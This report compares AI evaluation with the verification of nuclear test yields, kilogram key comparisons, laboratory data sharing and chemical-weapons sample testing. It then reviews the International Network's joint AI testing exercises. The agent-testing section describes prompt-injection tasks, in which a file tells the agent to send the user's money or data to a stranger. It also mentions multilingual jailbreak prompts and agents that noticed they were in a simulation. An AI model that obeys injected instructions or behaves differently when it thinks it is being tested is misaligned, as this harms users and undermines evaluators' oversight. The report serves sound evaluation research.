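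The treaty's original protocol provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration tests at each distinct site. It had no provision for checking those yields independently, and many experts doubted that they would be very useful. Their doubt was reasonable, because if a country halved every yield it declared, its explosions would still fall on a straight line, but with a different *a*.

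### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private group got instruments into the Soviet Union before the American government did. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million, funded largely by American foundations.

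The organisation wanted a test ban and openly aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to one. That motive is a reason for caution about its claims, but university seismologists chose and ran the equipment. Teams from San Diego, Reno and Boulder opened the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), written jointly by Americans and Soviets, describes the stations, which stood on granite at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu and had boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to get the sensors away from surface noise. Soviet staff were to live at the stations, while visiting Americans worked from a headquarters at Karkaralinsk. Land lines would carry the recordings to Moscow, and a computer link would connect Moscow with California.

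The stations couldn't settle the argument about past yields straight away because there were no nuclear explosions to record at first. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and didn't resume until February 1987. The scientists measured the background noise and studied how well waves travelled through the region.

In September 1987 they also recorded chemical explosions of known size, which Khalturin and colleagues list. Two 9-ton charges near Karaganda registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. A 20-ton charge at the test site should have registered about 3.2 by the Semipalatinsk formula, but it registered only 2.7 because the explosion blew out of the ground and wasted part of its energy. An accurate yield estimate therefore depends on how well the rock contained the blast as well as on the right formula.

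For the American half of the project, Soviet seismologists needed visas to inspect possible station sites around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration would let them visit only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring system it preferred. Moscow hadn't taken up that invitation, so the project's American members went ahead with choosing the sites without the Soviet seismologists.

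The project's clearest early effect was in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from such tests and accepted monitoring. The Natural Resources Defense Council claims some credit, saying influential moderates saw the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Shortly before the Reykjavik summit in October, the House dropped the measure when the administration agreed to send the threshold treaty to the Senate.

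### Each side measures the other's bomb

Official talks began to catch up in 1987. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to compare their methods on real explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports the terms announced that December. Each country would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX and the Soviet Union wanted to use seismic measurements, and the agreement allowed both.

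For CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and shortens it from one end. Instruments on the surface measure how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. The engineers then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The method doesn't rely on waves that have crossed a continent, so the hot rock under Nevada doesn't affect the result.

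With such a measurement, seismologists can correct their own line. Suppose the cable shows that a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk was 100 kilotons, and distant stations give it a magnitude of 5.95. If *b* is 0.75, then *a* must be 5.95 − 0.75 × 2 = 4.45, and they can use the corrected line to estimate the yields of other tests at that site, including old ones. The cable measurement has an error of a factor of about 1.3, which leaves *a* uncertain by nearly 0.1. The method also requires foreign staff at the site for every test, and it can't detect a secret test somewhere else. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could be as accurate as CORRTEX once a few such explosions had calibrated them, and that the foreign staff could then go home.

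The calibration could reveal past cheating, so a government that had cheated had good reason to avoid it. In July 1987, the Soviet Union itself proposed calibrating the sites, and the same report presents this as an argument that it hadn't been testing above the limit. The offer isn't conclusive evidence, because a government might expect to explain away an awkward result, but it is much stronger than a denial.

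The first joint test took place in Nevada in August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismologists later estimated the September explosion at about 112 kilotons from its first seismic waves, well within the planned range. In a statement issued on the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). "Nonintrusiveness" was a generous description, since foreign engineers had to drill beside a bomb. The White House also had little time to analyse the second explosion before issuing the statement, and it had been promoting CORRTEX all along.

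Evidence from a third country was less open to that objection. Ringdal (1989) compared recordings from NORSAR, a large seismic array in Norway, with Soviet yield figures for explosions at Semipalatinsk. He found that Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, could give very accurate yields when the signal was strong enough. The Soviet Union had no control over the Norwegian instruments, so it would have struggled to invent a yield for each explosion that matched the recordings. It could still have understated every yield by the same proportion, which is why an independent measurement at the site was valuable. Ringdal also found that the P-wave bias differed between the north-east and south-west of the Shagan River area, the part of the site used for the largest tests, so a calibration from one explosion didn't necessarily apply even a few kilometres away.

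### How much did the measurements matter?

The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the joint experiments for this outcome. In a Russian retrospective, Amramina and Pilipenko give much of the credit to the scientists of 1986, who they say got the talks moving and showed that politicians sometimes need outside help.

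The timing makes it unlikely that accuracy was the main obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that the Carter administration left the Threshold Test Ban Treaty unratified because it wanted a complete ban instead. The Reagan administration then rejected the treaty over verification, but it also believed that further limits on testing would harm American security for the foreseeable future, an objection that better seismometers could not have addressed.

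American officials also changed the accuracy they required. In 1974 they accepted a factor of two, at a lower level of statistical confidence than later became usual. In the 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, which was also the figure for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people believed officials had chosen the new standard to fit the new system. By then the scientific case for a larger bias correction had been building for years, but Americans would not have lowered a cable into a hole at Semipalatinsk without Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 and the thaw that followed.

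The measurements still allowed a senator who distrusted Moscow to vote for the treaty in 1990 without taking Moscow's word for its yields, which goodwill alone couldn't have done. Hafemeister, drawing on his experience of this ratification and two others, concludes that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political by the time of the final vote. The joint experiment came late by that standard, 14 years after the treaty was signed.

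The nearest equivalent for AI rivals is comparing scores on the same open-weight model, which would be much cheaper than a nuclear explosion but less decisive. Two good tests of hacking ability can disagree because they measure different skills, whereas an explosion's yield is a single physical quantity on which two good methods must agree. No physical measurement can show which hacking test is right.

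### A shared network that leaves the verdict to states

The two superpowers in the threshold treaty had their own instruments, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also had to work for countries with hardly any. It bans all nuclear test explosions and opened for signature in 1996. Although it has not entered into force, its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Stations record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

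Host countries generally operate the stations to common standards and send the data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre. The centre gives all member states the raw recordings, along with bulletins that give the location and size of each event it has found. Governments can repeat the analysis at their own national data centres, and the CTBTO supplies software and training to those that need them. A small country can therefore start with the same recordings as the United States, even if it has far fewer people to study them.

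The centre can filter out events that look like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves states to judge whether an event was a bomb test. This is sensible, because governments that would never let an international body rule against them or their allies can still agree on what the instruments recorded. However, it also allows a government to reject an obvious conclusion because it dislikes it.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, held between 2006 and 2017. The ground waves showed that explosions had occurred, but only radioactive traces can show directly that an explosion was nuclear. The network found none after the 2009 test, and detected radioactive gas from the February 2013 test only after 55 days. The yields remain uncertain, and published estimates for the largest test, in 2017, differ by more than a factor of two. No foreigner has calibrated the North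 Korean site, so analysts have to use constants from other sites, as the Americans once did for Kazakhstan. The network also couldn't confirm North Korea's claim that its January 2016 test was a hydrogen bomb, which many experts doubted.

These cases were easy in one respect, because the country that set off the bombs wanted everyone to know. A government with something to hide could try a very small test in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal up to 70 times weaker. Mining blasts proved less of a problem than some experts feared in the early 1990s, when they thought the blasts would swamp the network with signals like those of small nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues report that seismologists detect about a hundred times fewer such blasts than the size of the charges would suggest, because mines usually fire many small charges in sequence and most of the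 energy never becomes a strong seismic wave.

The Vienna arrangement depends on the fact that an explosion shakes the ground under other countries, where anyone with a seismometer can record it whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A closed model on its developer's computers produces no signal that outsiders can record. A centre that distributed raw records of AI tests would first have to get them from the developer or the tester, and a relying party would want to know which ones had been withheld.

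## How do laboratories show that others can accept their results?

Governments routinely accept results from foreign laboratories without repeating the work, because somebody has checked the laboratories. Foreign seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but most measurements that governments accept from abroad produce no signal that outsiders can record. An official in Nairobi can't check from her desk whether a steel cylinder weighs one kilogram, as its German certificate states. Nor can she check a toxicity study on rats or a report that a soil sample contained nerve agent.

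### Ten laboratories and a kilogram

A national metrology institute is the laboratory responsible for a country's measurement standards. The American one is NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Regulators used to want measurements that traced to their own country's institute, which became awkward as trade spread, according to *Rapport BIPM-2015/01* (2015). In October 1999 the directors of 38 institutes signed the CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement to recognise each other's work. The CIPM is the committee that supervises the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures outside Paris.

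The arrangement works as follows:

1. A committee of specialists chooses a "key comparison", a measurement that tests the main techniques in a field.
2. Several institutes measure the same object, or send their own objects to one laboratory that compares them.
3. The committee calculates a reference value from the results.
4. The BIPM publishes every institute's result under its name, with its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation.
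5. Each institute declares which measurements it offers to customers and how accurate they are. Institutes from its region and then a joint committee of all the regions review the list, and the other signatories recognise certificates that fall within it.

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, the Planck constant, instead of a metal cylinder in a vault, so any institute with good enough equipment can produce its own kilogram. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and others work out the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. In *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) compare kilograms that ten laboratories, including some from the United States, China and Taiwan, sent to the BIPM. To take part, a laboratory needed a peer-reviewed publication of its method, with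 a detailed list of possible errors.

The usual way to score a laboratory is

*E*ₙ = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(*U*_lab² + *U*_ref²).

Here *U* is the expanded uncertainty, the margin on either side of a reported value that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A laboratory passes if its score is between −1 and 1, because its result is then no further from the reference value than the stated margins allow.

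Taiwan's laboratory passed easily. Measured against the BIPM's own standards, its value was 0.0040 milligrams too high and the reference value was 0.0107 milligrams too low, a difference of 0.0147 milligrams. The laboratory's expanded uncertainty was 0.0742 milligrams and the reference's was 0.0128 milligrams. The combined uncertainty is the square root of 0.0742² + 0.0128², or 0.0753 milligrams, and dividing the difference by it gives about 0.2.

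One of the two kilograms from China's institute, a steel cylinder labelled B22, failed. It was 0.1736 milligrams above the reference, with a combined uncertainty of 0.0735, which gives a score of about 2.4. The scores below are calculated from the published figures. (If a laboratory's result helped set the reference, its own error is partly in the reference, so the formula subtracts *U*_ref² instead of adding it.)

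| Laboratory | Deviation (mg) | Expanded uncertainty (mg) | *E*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NIST) | −0.0043 | 0.0236 | −0.2 |
| Taiwan | +0.0147 | 0.0753 | 0.2 |
| Switzerland | −0.0404 | 0.1075 | −0.4 |
| China, first kilogram | −0.0215 | 0.0572 | −0.4 |
| Canada | +0.0202 | 0.0198 | 1.02 |
| China, cylinder B22 | +0.1736 | 0.0735 | 2.4 |

The Swiss laboratory passed and the Canadian one narrowly failed, although the Swiss result was twice as far from the reference. A laboratory fails on *E*ₙ when its result is further from the reference than the stated uncertainty allows. The Canadian laboratory claimed the smallest uncertainty and may have been unlucky, since with ten honest laboratories there is about a 40% chance that at least one will land outside its 95% margin. The results as a whole passed a standard test of consistency.

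A laboratory could pass more often by claiming a huge uncertainty, but that figure then goes on its public list of services, where customers can see that other institutes do better. The laboratory's result also counts for less in the reference value, which is an average that gives more weight to results with smaller claimed uncertainties. Halving the claimed uncertainty quadruples the weight, so laboratories also have an incentive to claim too little uncertainty.

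### What happens to a laboratory that fails

The BIPM asked China's institute to check its figures for B22. The institute found nothing wrong, and nobody could identify a clear cause for the bad result. The best guess was that the cylinder had lost about 0.2 milligrams between the main measurement and the first check of its stability. Both sides agreed to leave B22 out of the calculation. The report still lists its figures with the rest, so readers who suspect that dropping an unexplained bad result made the laboratory look better can redo the calculation with B22 included.

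If a serious deviation persists, the arrangement requires a public note of it, and the institute must then either withdraw the affected service or state a larger uncertainty. The arrangement imposes no fine, creates no legal obligations, and does not bind regulators in the signing institute's country. Laboratories mostly pay for their own measurements, and member states fund the BIPM.

Participation is wide despite these seemingly weak penalties. BIPM (2026) told the World Trade Organization that institutes from more than 100 countries take part, covering about 98% of the world's economic output. In mid-November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* listed 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 recognised measurement services. It probably helps that an institute gains little by misreporting a kilogram and that any competent rival could catch it.

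The kilogram also shows that laboratories can cooperate before their results fully agree. In 2017 the best measurements of the Planck constant were not statistically consistent with each other, so specialists decided that institutes should use a "consensus value" for the kilogram until their experiments matched better. BIPM describes this value as a plain average based on the last three comparisons, and BIPM (2025) set 1 March 2026 as the date for the latest version. Using it keeps a kilogram in Ottawa equal to one in Beijing while physicists look for the errors in their experiments, though nobody claims that the average is the true kilogram.

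### How a weaker laboratory joins

Only the most experienced laboratories normally take part in the global comparisons. Others join a regional comparison that includes at least one laboratory from the global one. Suppose this linking laboratory measured 0.01 milligrams above the global reference, and a regional participant measured 0.03 milligrams above the linking laboratory. The participant's value is then about 0.04 milligrams above the global reference. The link adds some uncertainty, but under the rules the regional result has the same status as a global one.

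A comparison can involve as few as two laboratories. On 9 November 2026 the BIPM published one between Mexico and Germany on instruments that measure vibration, and the next day it listed two new services from Uzbekistan. A country can also ask the BIPM or another institute to calibrate its standards, and the BIPM runs training and laboratory placements. In October 2026 member states passed a resolution on "universal adherence" to the treaty behind the system, according to BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). The draft had proposed a new observer status for countries outside the treaty.

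Recognised services are still distributed very unequally. The consultancy Mesopartner found that in June 2020 European institutes had 44% of them and African institutes 2.5%. But a small institute can start with a single service it does well, such as weighing, and other countries will recognise that one.

### A duty to accept chemical data

Regulators need toxicity tests before they allow a new pesticide on the market. In 1981 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, began a system for sharing safety data that, unlike the metrologists' arrangement, binds governments. According to the OECD, all 38 of its members and seven other countries take part, and each must accept data from the others if the laboratory used the OECD's test methods and followed its principles of good laboratory practice.

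The company that wants to sell the chemical pays for the test and often runs it, so the system has to work with data from an interested party. American regulators introduced good laboratory practice rules in the 1970s after inspectors found sloppy and faked animal studies. The rules are mostly about keeping records, which should let an inspector reconstruct years later what happened to each animal. A laboratory writes a plan before the study starts, makes one named person responsible, has staff outside the study check the work, and archives the raw data.

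Each country inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically examine the inspectors. A government that doubts a foreign study can ask the laboratory's home country to audit it. If inspectors find serious failures, they tell the other governments, which can refuse the data. The system also needs agreed test methods, because a laboratory can follow all the rules and still run an uninformative study.

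Each state makes its own judgment, as with the nuclear monitoring network. The OECD doesn't ask governments to agree, so two of them can read the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about the pesticide.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that this system and the OECD's related work on chemicals save more than €309 million a year. About two thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. Some 11 new ones reach the market each year, and testing one costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million for all 11. The average pesticide goes on sale in 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that without the system, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data and require new tests. The extra cost would be

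2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million a year.

The weak point is the 35%, which comes from a 2018 survey that asked companies what would happen if the system didn't exist, so nobody has observed it. If regulators would repeat only 10% of the tests, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, because regulators would be unlikely to accept 65% of data from methods that differed from their own. That is plausible, though the companies that answered also benefit from the system. The cost estimate includes meetings, travel and OECD staff but leaves out national inspectors and the laboratories' record-keeping. The saving is probably large, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as €309 million.

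A country with few laboratories benefits from the system without running any tests, because it receives the same study as Germany or Japan and needs only people who can read it. A country outside the OECD can first join provisionally. It must then accept other members' data, but they don't accept its data until it has built up its own inspectorate and they have examined it, which takes a few years.

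### Split samples and the Salisbury poisoning

Laboratories that test for chemical weapons have to convince governments that may badly want them to be wrong. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples from its investigations only to laboratories it has designated. The United States, Russia and China all have designated laboratories. Governments mostly run and pay for these laboratories.

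To win designation from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a laboratory has to do well in three proficiency tests. The OPCW sends out samples, such as soil or water, secretly spiked with chemicals related to weapons. The laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and must normally support each identification with two different techniques. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the whole test. Designated laboratories must take part again at least once a year, and a laboratory whose grades slip stops receiving real samples until its grades recover.

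In a real investigation, inspectors seal and divide the samples, and the inspected country may keep a share. At least two designated laboratories analyse them. The OPCW adds control samples, so a laboratory can't tell which samples came from the investigation. If each laboratory wrongly reported a nerve agent in one clean sample out of 100, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly report one in the same clean sample only once in 10,000. Splitting doesn't help if somebody contaminated the sample beforehand, because both laboratories would correctly report a chemical that shouldn't have been there. Inspectors therefore keep a record of who has held each sample.

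In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory identified a Novichok nerve agent, and the government blamed Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the identification. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and on 12 April the organisation announced that designated laboratories had confirmed the British finding. It did not say who had made or used the poison.

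Russia rejected the finding. Two days later its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had also found BZ, a different chemical agent, and that the OPCW had left this out. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had found a chemical used to make BZ, which the OPCW had put in a control sample to check the laboratories' work. Because the laboratories' reports are confidential, the public could not check this explanation.

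Lavrov accepted that the Swiss laboratory had also found the nerve agent, but called its high concentration suspicious. The split samples therefore settled much of the chemistry, but left a dispute over how the poison had got there, which no laboratory could resolve. More than 20 governments had already expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the OPCW published anything, relying on Britain's word and their own intelligence.

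### What AI testers have and what they lack

All these systems depend on an object that stays the same while different people examine it. AI testers can meet this condition better than metrologists can. One of Taiwan's cylinders lost 15 millionths of a gram during the kilogram comparison, but two copies of an open-weight model are identical, and anyone can confirm this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. For a closed model, the developer would have to give every tester the same frozen version.

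Setting the reference value is harder. Nobody knows exactly how good a model is at hacking, just as nobody knew the exact kilogram, but for the kilogram an average of several institutes' results was good enough to show which ones disagreed with the rest. For dangerous capabilities, the outlier may be the best tester. If four institutes get a model through 30% of a cyber range and a fifth gets it through 80%, the fifth probably has the better harness, and an attacker could build one too. Averaging the five would hide the most important result. Testers who all use the same software can also all miss the same skill. Shared errors are less of a risk for the kilogram, because the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere, two ways of measuring it, have little physics in common.

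AI testers could adopt proficiency tests like the OPCW's more easily than reference values like the BIPM's. An organiser could secretly train one copy of an open-weight model to have a harmless but unusual skill, mix it with ordinary copies, and ask each institute which one has it. An institute that missed the skill would fail, and its "we found nothing" in other evaluations would be weak evidence. An institute that reported the skill in an ordinary copy would also fail. The test wouldn't require anyone's unreleased model, so a new institute in Kenya could take the same one as AISI.

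AI testers are furthest behind on known uncertainty. They can calculate the error that comes from making only ten runs, but rarely the error that comes from their choice of harness. Suppose one tester had run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the plain harness and another in the one with OpenAI's features, and each had claimed to be accurate to within 5 points. Their scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would give

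37.2 / √(5² + 5²) ≈ 5.3,

which is much worse than cylinder B22, though neither tester made a mistake. To pass, each would have had to admit to an uncertainty of about 26 points. If a range that wide is embarrassing to publish, the testers can agree on a harness or describe exactly which one they used. NIST does something similar with its kilogram. It includes an allowance for scatter it can't explain, and after investigating the causes it cut that allowance from 24.3 to 8.8 parts in a billion.

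Periodic retesting mainly checks the laboratory, so it can use an old model even though developers replace theirs every few months. This helps because comparisons can be slow. The institutes in the kilogram comparison began measuring in autumn 2024, and the final report is dated December 2025. A two-year-old open-weight model would do for checking basic skills, but it would show less about whether the institute can get the best out of a new model with unfamiliar tools. Agreed test methods would go out of date faster. The OECD published around 45 new ones in roughly a decade, a pace better suited to tests on rats than to tests of AI models. Rules about records would last longer, because a plan written before the test and a complete archive of the runs are useful whatever the model can do.

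The International Network's joint exercises are the obvious place to start on most of this. A duty to accept each other's data would be much harder to agree on. The OECD's members could agree to one because they all wanted to sell chemicals to each other, and because a rat study doesn't reveal military secrets.

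## What has joint testing of AI models achieved?

The International Network's members have published three joint exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each, several government institutes tested the same models, compared their work and tried to explain the differences. Although they insisted every time that the scores were not the main purpose, the exercises are the best public evidence of how much competent testers disagree when none of them has an obvious reason to mislead the others.

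*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the published reports. The last column below comes from that record.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14, in one test | US, UK, Singapore |
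| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests, hacking | 10 | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | Unnamed, open and closed | Fraud, leaks of private data and hacking by AI agents | 9 | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

### Three scores on one school maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise to find out what happens when three institutes run the same test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on deliberately easy public benchmarks, which they admitted probably could not tell good models apart.

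On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The American score was 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. Staff then swapped code and records, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much they let the model write. Once staff had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

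The correction amounted to about 83 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. If Singapore had published 89.9% on its own, outsiders would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model would make up answers to them. The F1 score is higher when the model's response contains more of the correct answer and less extra text.

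| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

Nobody had made a mistake this time. The Americans had simply spent longer improving their instructions. The quoted margins are about the size of one standard error for a test of this length, so doubling them gives margins of roughly 95%. By the score that metrologists use to compare kilograms, the American and British results then differ by

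9.4 / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 9.4,

where anything above 1 is a failure. The margins allowed for chance in the choice of questions but not for the choice of prompt. The institutes' remedy was to report the spread of results across prompting strategies, which tells a relying party more than any one of the three figures.

The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute wrote its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have widened the gap.

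The three institutes used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and AISI's Inspect. They did not attribute the gaps to either platform, and they published no comparison that changed only the platform. In the later exercises, Singapore mostly ran its tests on Moonshot and AISI ran its own on Inspect, so it is unclear how much the choice of platform matters.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

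Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which tested whether models handle harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models. A third model graded the answers, and then institute staff who knew each language graded them too.

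Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Jailbreaks drew unacceptable answers most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, the automated grader had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what kind of hair the test needs. Only the automated grader accepted this answer.

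The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' shorter summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), links such disagreements especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures don't fit that explanation very well. Japanese, which has plenty of training data, had the most disagreement, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%.

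Human grading had problems too. Most languages had only a few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer worked as tests of malicious use. Machine translation into Cantonese also repeatedly lapsed into Mandarin. Even so, Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers rather than graders' subjectivity.

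Vij and colleagues describe both models Singapore tested, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. Gemma 2 has 27 billion, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion, so either the size or the name is probably wrong, and anyone who wants to repeat the test needs to know which.

AISI led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. It ran the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark ten times each in English and Korean, and did the same number of runs on 13,000 prompts from France. The members had learned from the maths test, so they agreed on prompts and used Inspect from the start, which saved a good deal of reconciling afterwards. Their summary gives no success rates.

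### AI agents, without the United States

Nine members took part in the third exercise. The United States had led the first and helped analyse the second, but it did not join the third, and the members gave no reason for this in their reports. The members still used CAISI's version of Cybench.

This exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked for something criminal, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group was vague or carried a hidden risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one contained a password.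 The tools were fake, so no agent could do real damage.

On average, a larger closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and a smaller open one in about 23%. These rates are far below those for chat in the second exercise, which the members take as a sign that agents are harder to make safe. They may well be right, but they admit that the models and tasks were different. The scoring rule also lowered the rates. In the vague tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't work the tools, so it could look dangerous when it was only incompetent. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution.

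Translation was harder than it had been with chat, because translators also had to handle the tools' code. If they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One filled in an American social security application for an invented person while urging the user to treat such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

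This time the members used two automated graders, which disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks. The languages with the most disagreement were mostly Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that India was not a member and that Kenya had no say over the grading method, so the people best placed to notice these faults had the least control over the graders. Kenyan staff did write ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them.

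In the hacking part, AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results:

- The choice of benchmark mattered most.
- More detailed instructions, or the loss of a single tool, made no significant difference.
- Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, although one model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.
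- A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hurt one model but not the other.

Seah and colleagues report that Model E performed worse at higher temperatures. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, names Model F instead. The error is probably in the summary, because the full report explains the effect at length. But the models are anonymous, so an outsider can't check by running them.

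The repeated attempts also cast doubt on Singapore's part of the exercise. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and the other model did the same on 39. Singapore's pass rates come from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages mean very little. Running every task ten times in nine languages, with people reading the results, would have been a lot of work.

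### What the members agreed in San Diego and Seoul

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The Network's members turned to writing guidance instead. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they met in San Diego in December 2025, where they also confirmed the Network's new name and its focus on measurement.

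UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they start, and match their elicitation to that purpose. They should check results for faults, report their uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. They should also describe each evaluation separately, explain its methods well enough for others to repeat it, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

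It's hard to imagine anyone voting against these. The members left the more contentious matters open:

- whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it

When one member should accept another's result was on neither list.

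In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for independent evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing tests that software can grade. Their main advice is as follows:

1. Define what the test should measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it, is hard enough and is unlikely to have been in the models' training data.
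2. Grade every model's answers in the same way. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.
3. Split the questions. Use two to five for first trials and 70% to 80% for improving the prompts, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.
4. Run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
5. Check automated graders against human judgements on a sample.
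6. Keep complete records of the tested model and the grader, including the model version, provider and settings.
7. Read those records for cheating, refusals and signs that the model knew it was in a test. Compare early results with the developer's own scores, in case the provider is running the model badly.

This advice would have settled the argument over SQuAD2.0. The American prompt was legitimate if the aim was to find the model's best performance and the Americans refined the prompt on questions that were not used for the final score.

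But splitting the questions makes small tests less precise. A tester with 156 tasks, as in the third exercise, would have about 39 left for the final score. If the model passed half of them, the 95% margin would be about 16 percentage points either way, compared with 8 for all 156. The members call their percentages for the split a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions might do better to write more.

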